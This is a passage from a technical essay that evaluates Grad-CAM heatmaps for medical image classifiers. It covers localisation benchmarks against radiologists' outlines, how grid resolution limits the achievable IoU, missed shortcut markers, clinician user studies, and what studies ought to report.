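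Normal images may also have lowered the score. Mei and colleagues list 570 benign images, the sum of the collection's 437 benign and 133 normal images. A normal image has no lesion, so highlighting anything in it gives a Dice score of 0. If the average includes these images, a score of 0.16 corresponds to about 0.19 on images with a lesion.

Comparisons within one study are safer. Mei and colleagues used the same images, layers and threshold for both kinds of pretraining, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.29 reflects a real change in the heatmaps. But Choe and colleagues found for photographs that a fixed threshold gives higher scores to heatmaps with broad peaks, so part of the change may be in the heatmaps' shape rather than their location.

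### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical benchmark. Two experienced radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to show how well people agree, according to *Solving the 'black box'*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Grad-CAM did best of the seven explanation methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

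*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used these outlines to test two networks trained at another hospital. Its heatmaps came from the input to global average pooling in DenseNet-121, where Grad-CAM is exact, and from the first normalisation step of the last block in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The heatmap's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

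The average doesn't show how much results differ between diseases. On images from the training hospital, DenseNet-121's heatmaps peaked inside the labelled box for 96% of enlarged hearts. At two hospitals in Vietnam, the peak fell inside the box for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening, which affects the lining around the lungs.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM localised findings better when the network was more confident, but a confident prediction can still have a poor outline. In *SHAMSUL* (2023), another comparison with an expert's outlines on chest X-rays, the best match for lung opacity had an IoU of 0.35 and a predicted probability of 0.54. The most confident prediction of lung opacity (0.63) had an IoU of 0.23, and the most confident prediction of a support device such as a tube (0.93) had an IoU of 0.18.

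Accuracy is no better a guide to heatmap quality. In *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023) trained nine networks to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. They measured heatmap quality by subtracting the average heatmap value outside the radiologists' outline from the average inside it, so a higher difference is better.

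| Network | Accuracy | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 0.186 |
| VGG-19 | 83.2% | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.6% | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 0.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 0.142 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 0.183 |
| ViT, small | 85.8% | 0.052 |
| ViT, base | 86.2% | 0.081 |
| ViT, large | 84.4% | 0.051 |

VGG-16 had the second-lowest accuracy and the largest difference, and depth had no consistent effect among the ResNets. The results also varied greatly from image to image, and every network produced some heatmaps that were brighter outside the outline than inside.

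The transformers' low scores are harder to interpret. Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao used the last convolutional layer for VGG, the final bottleneck block for ResNet and "the final block layer before the classification token is processed" for the transformers. The last section of a transformer can have zero gradients for the patch tokens, so the exact choice of output may explain part of the gap between the transformers and the CNNs. The CNNs also did better on a second measure, which averages over thresholds.

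*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compares four CNNs with ViT-Base on CT scans of lung cancer. It defines measures of localisation, faithfulness and consistency but gives no values for them, so its findings about heatmaps come from ten sample images. Those findings also conflict, since the abstract reports that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the transformer, while the results section describes the transformer's heatmaps as the most precise. Precise localisation and poor faithfulness could coexist, but ten images are too few to establish either.

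The proposed localisation measure divides the overlap between mask and tumour by the area of the tumour alone, so even a mask covering the whole image gets a perfect score of 1.

A low localisation score doesn't prove that a network ignored the disease. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), networks recognised pituitary tumours in brain scans with over 94% accuracy, yet the heatmap peaked inside the tumour less than 13% of the time and had less than 6% of its total value there. The networks may have used other tissue, or Grad-CAM may have misplaced the evidence, and users can't tell which from the scores alone.

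### A 20-pixel lesion on a grid of 32-pixel cells

Some outlines are impossible whatever the network has learned. Chapagai and colleagues' X-rays are 320 pixels wide and their DenseNet-121 ends with a 10×10 grid, so each cell covers 32×32 = 1,024 pixels. A square lesion 20 pixels wide covers 400. If the heatmap highlights exactly the cells that the lesion touches, and we draw them as plain blocks, the IoU depends on where the lesion happens to lie:

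| Position of the lesion | Cells highlighted | Area of the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside one cell | 1 | 1,024 | 0.39 |
| centred on the border between two cells | 2 | 2,048 | 0.20 |
| centred on the corner where four cells meet | 4 | 4,096 | 0.10 |

In the last two cases, leaving out some of the highlighted cells would lower the IoU further, so no threshold can reach the usual standard of 0.5.

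Smoothly enlarging the heatmap does not recover the lesion's exact position or size, even though the resulting mask can look precise. If one cell has the value 1 and its neighbours are 0, a threshold of 0.69 gives a mask about 20 pixels wide, centred on the cell rather than the lesion. A lesion 10 or 30 pixels wide could have produced the same heatmap.

The same heatmap can still be useful for pointing. A 20-pixel lesion that fits inside a 32-pixel cell always covers the cell's midpoint, so the pointing game would count a hit if that cell has the highest value. Users can reasonably expect this level of precision from the last layer.

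Users can get more detail, but each method has a drawback. An earlier layer has smaller cells, but Grad-CAM is no longer exact there. A network trained on larger images would still have 32-pixel cells, but the lesion would cover more of them. If the original X-ray is 1,024 pixels wide, the lesion is 64 pixels wide and spans about two cells in each direction, which is still too few for a detailed outline.

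Yue and colleagues got better results by using the heatmap to choose a region and another method to outline it. LayerCAM's masks alone had a Dice score of 0.40. Using them to choose among candidate regions from conventional image processing raised the score to 0.67. They then drew a box around the chosen region and gave it to the Segment Anything Model, a general model for outlining objects, which raised the score to 0.74. The final outline shows where the lesion is, but it no longer shows which pixels the classifier used.

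### Noticing that a network relies on the wrong thing

A user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on faces or clothing doesn't need an exact outline of either. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. Grad-CAM heatmaps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, which were useful cues because 78% of the doctors in the pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

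The idea came from the heatmaps, but the counts and the retraining were much firmer evidence for it. A coarse map was enough because a face often covers several of the map's cells and the same pattern appeared in many pictures.

The equivalent in medicine is a network that relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for the medical imaging society MICCAI, simulates this with a small CNN. Every pneumonia image has a bright square at the top left, and every normal image has one at the bottom right. The network was 100% accurate on marked test images and 67% on unmarked ones. In one example, removing the marker lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from 100% to 40%.

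Grad-CAM missed the square marker in that example. It put 2% of its total value on the marker, which covers 1.6% of the image, so a uniform map would have done about as well. A map made by covering one patch at a time and measuring the change in probability put almost 100% of its value on the marker.

The coarse grid, which MICCAI's tutorial blames, can't be the whole explanation. Even on a 4×4 grid, a heatmap whose only bright cell lay over the marker would put about a quarter of its value inside the square. Averaging the gradients is a more likely cause. A bright square supports pneumonia at the top left and counts against it at the bottom right, so the gradients of a channel that detects bright squares may largely cancel out, as in the earlier fur example with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. Grad-CAM did highlight the planted square in Birchfield's experiment, but there the square always meant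 "automobile", so its gradients would not cancel in this way.

A highlighted marker is therefore worth investigating, but a heatmap that doesn't highlight one is poor evidence that the network ignores it.

Every mask made from a heatmap includes the heatmap's peak, so a shortcut at the peak appears at any threshold. A shortcut in a weaker region can drop out of the mask as the threshold rises, like the water in the duck example, so users looking for shortcuts should inspect the whole heatmap before applying a threshold.

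Changing the layer is riskier. Čižmárová, Dostálová and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligent Method Grad-CAM in Medical Images Processing*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise stages of dementia in brain MRI scans. At the last layer, a few heatmaps highlighted the background outside the brain. They built a tool for switching layers and found that using an earlier layer sometimes moved the highlight into the brain.

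The map from the earlier layer looks more plausible but isn't necessarily more faithful. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to use pixels unrelated to the brain's anatomy. If so, switching layers hid evidence of the problem. But a map cell outside the brain can also respond to pixels inside it, in which case the first map was misleading. Replacing the background and checking whether the prediction changes would help distinguish these two cases, and this test doesn't depend on the layer or threshold.

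Čižmárová and colleagues chose the layer automatically for each image by combining the network's confidence with the heatmap's intensity and concentration. But the confidence is the same whichever layer Grad-CAM uses, so only the heatmap's intensity and concentration can affect which layer is chosen. They then drew the outline at a fixed threshold of 0.6.

### Whether heatmaps help people judge a prediction

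In early user tests, Selvaraju and colleagues asked people which of two objects a visualisation was explaining. With Guided Grad-CAM, they were right 61% of the time. People also used it to judge correctly that VGG-16 was more reliable than AlexNet. But Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation tests, so a visualisation can help people with these tasks without being faithful to the network.

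Medical users often like the heatmaps. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* reports a survey in which twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at 3 or more out of 5 and six rated it lower, some of them worried about bias and inaccurate explanations. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but noticed that 9% highlighted visible artefacts. All 100 predictions were correct, so the review couldn't show whether wrong predictions come with less plausible heatmaps.

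In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. Because the heatmaps always came second, some of the gain may have come from seeing the same scans again. Showing the heatmaps first to half of the readers would have separated the two effects.

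Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can reveal errors. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the heatmap's total value inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. A uniform map scores 1. With DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and false alarms.

Adding heatmap concentration to the network's confidence hardly improved error detection at any site, and with DenseNet-121 it made detection worse at the Vietnamese hospitals. Of the network's positive findings at those hospitals, 56.6% were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting findings by heatmap concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

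These results matter because Grad-CAM was exact for this network. A false alarm can result from strong but misleading evidence inside the chest. A faithful heatmap will then highlight a plausible place, and choosing a better layer wouldn't fix that.

Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists would respond to the heatmaps, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. Together, that finding and their own results are a good reason not to treat a plausible heatmap as a second opinion.

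### What a study should report

Most of these problems would be easier to judge if papers gave a few more details:

1. The exact layer and output. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) reviews earlier chest-imaging papers and flags several whose heatmaps could highlight the wrong places, because they used various layers or networks with several fully connected layers at the end. Readers can only make this check if they know the network and the layer.

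2. The normalisation. Without it, a threshold such as 180 has no clear meaning, and Grad-CAM's failure at 210 in the breast study is hard to explain. Kim and colleagues' results on photographs also show that changing the normalisation can change which method scores best.

3. The threshold rule and how the researchers chose it. They should say whether they fixed it in advance or tuned it, and on which images. A rule that keeps the top 20% also needs the typical size of the labelled region beside it, since that size limits the possible score.

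4. Results over a range of layers and thresholds. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of five methods, LayerCAM came third at a threshold of 180 and first at 200. The differences were small compared with the uncertainty, so a single threshold could easily have produced a misleading winner.

5. A centre-of-image baseline. In Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing tests, most ResNet-50 layers did worse than this baseline. It would also put the 96% for enlarged hearts in perspective, because the heart is a large target near the middle of a chest X-ray. For measures of how much of the heatmap lies in a region, a uniform map is the better baseline.

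6. A deletion test, with results for each class and a description of what replaces the deleted pixels. Čižmárová and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred ones. Confidence fell quickly for very mild dementia but often hardly changed for healthy brains, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. Running the test at each candidate layer would also have given them a better reason for choosing one than a plausible appearance.

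A deletion test can still miss a specific shortcut. On the marked X-ray in MICCAI's tutorial, Grad-CAM had a better deletion score (0.78, where lower is better) than integrated gradients (0.86), a method that averages pixel gradients between a blank image and the real one. Yet 57% of the attribution from integrated gradients fell on the marker, compared with 2% from Grad-CAM. Researchers who suspect a particular marker should also remove it and report how the predictions change.
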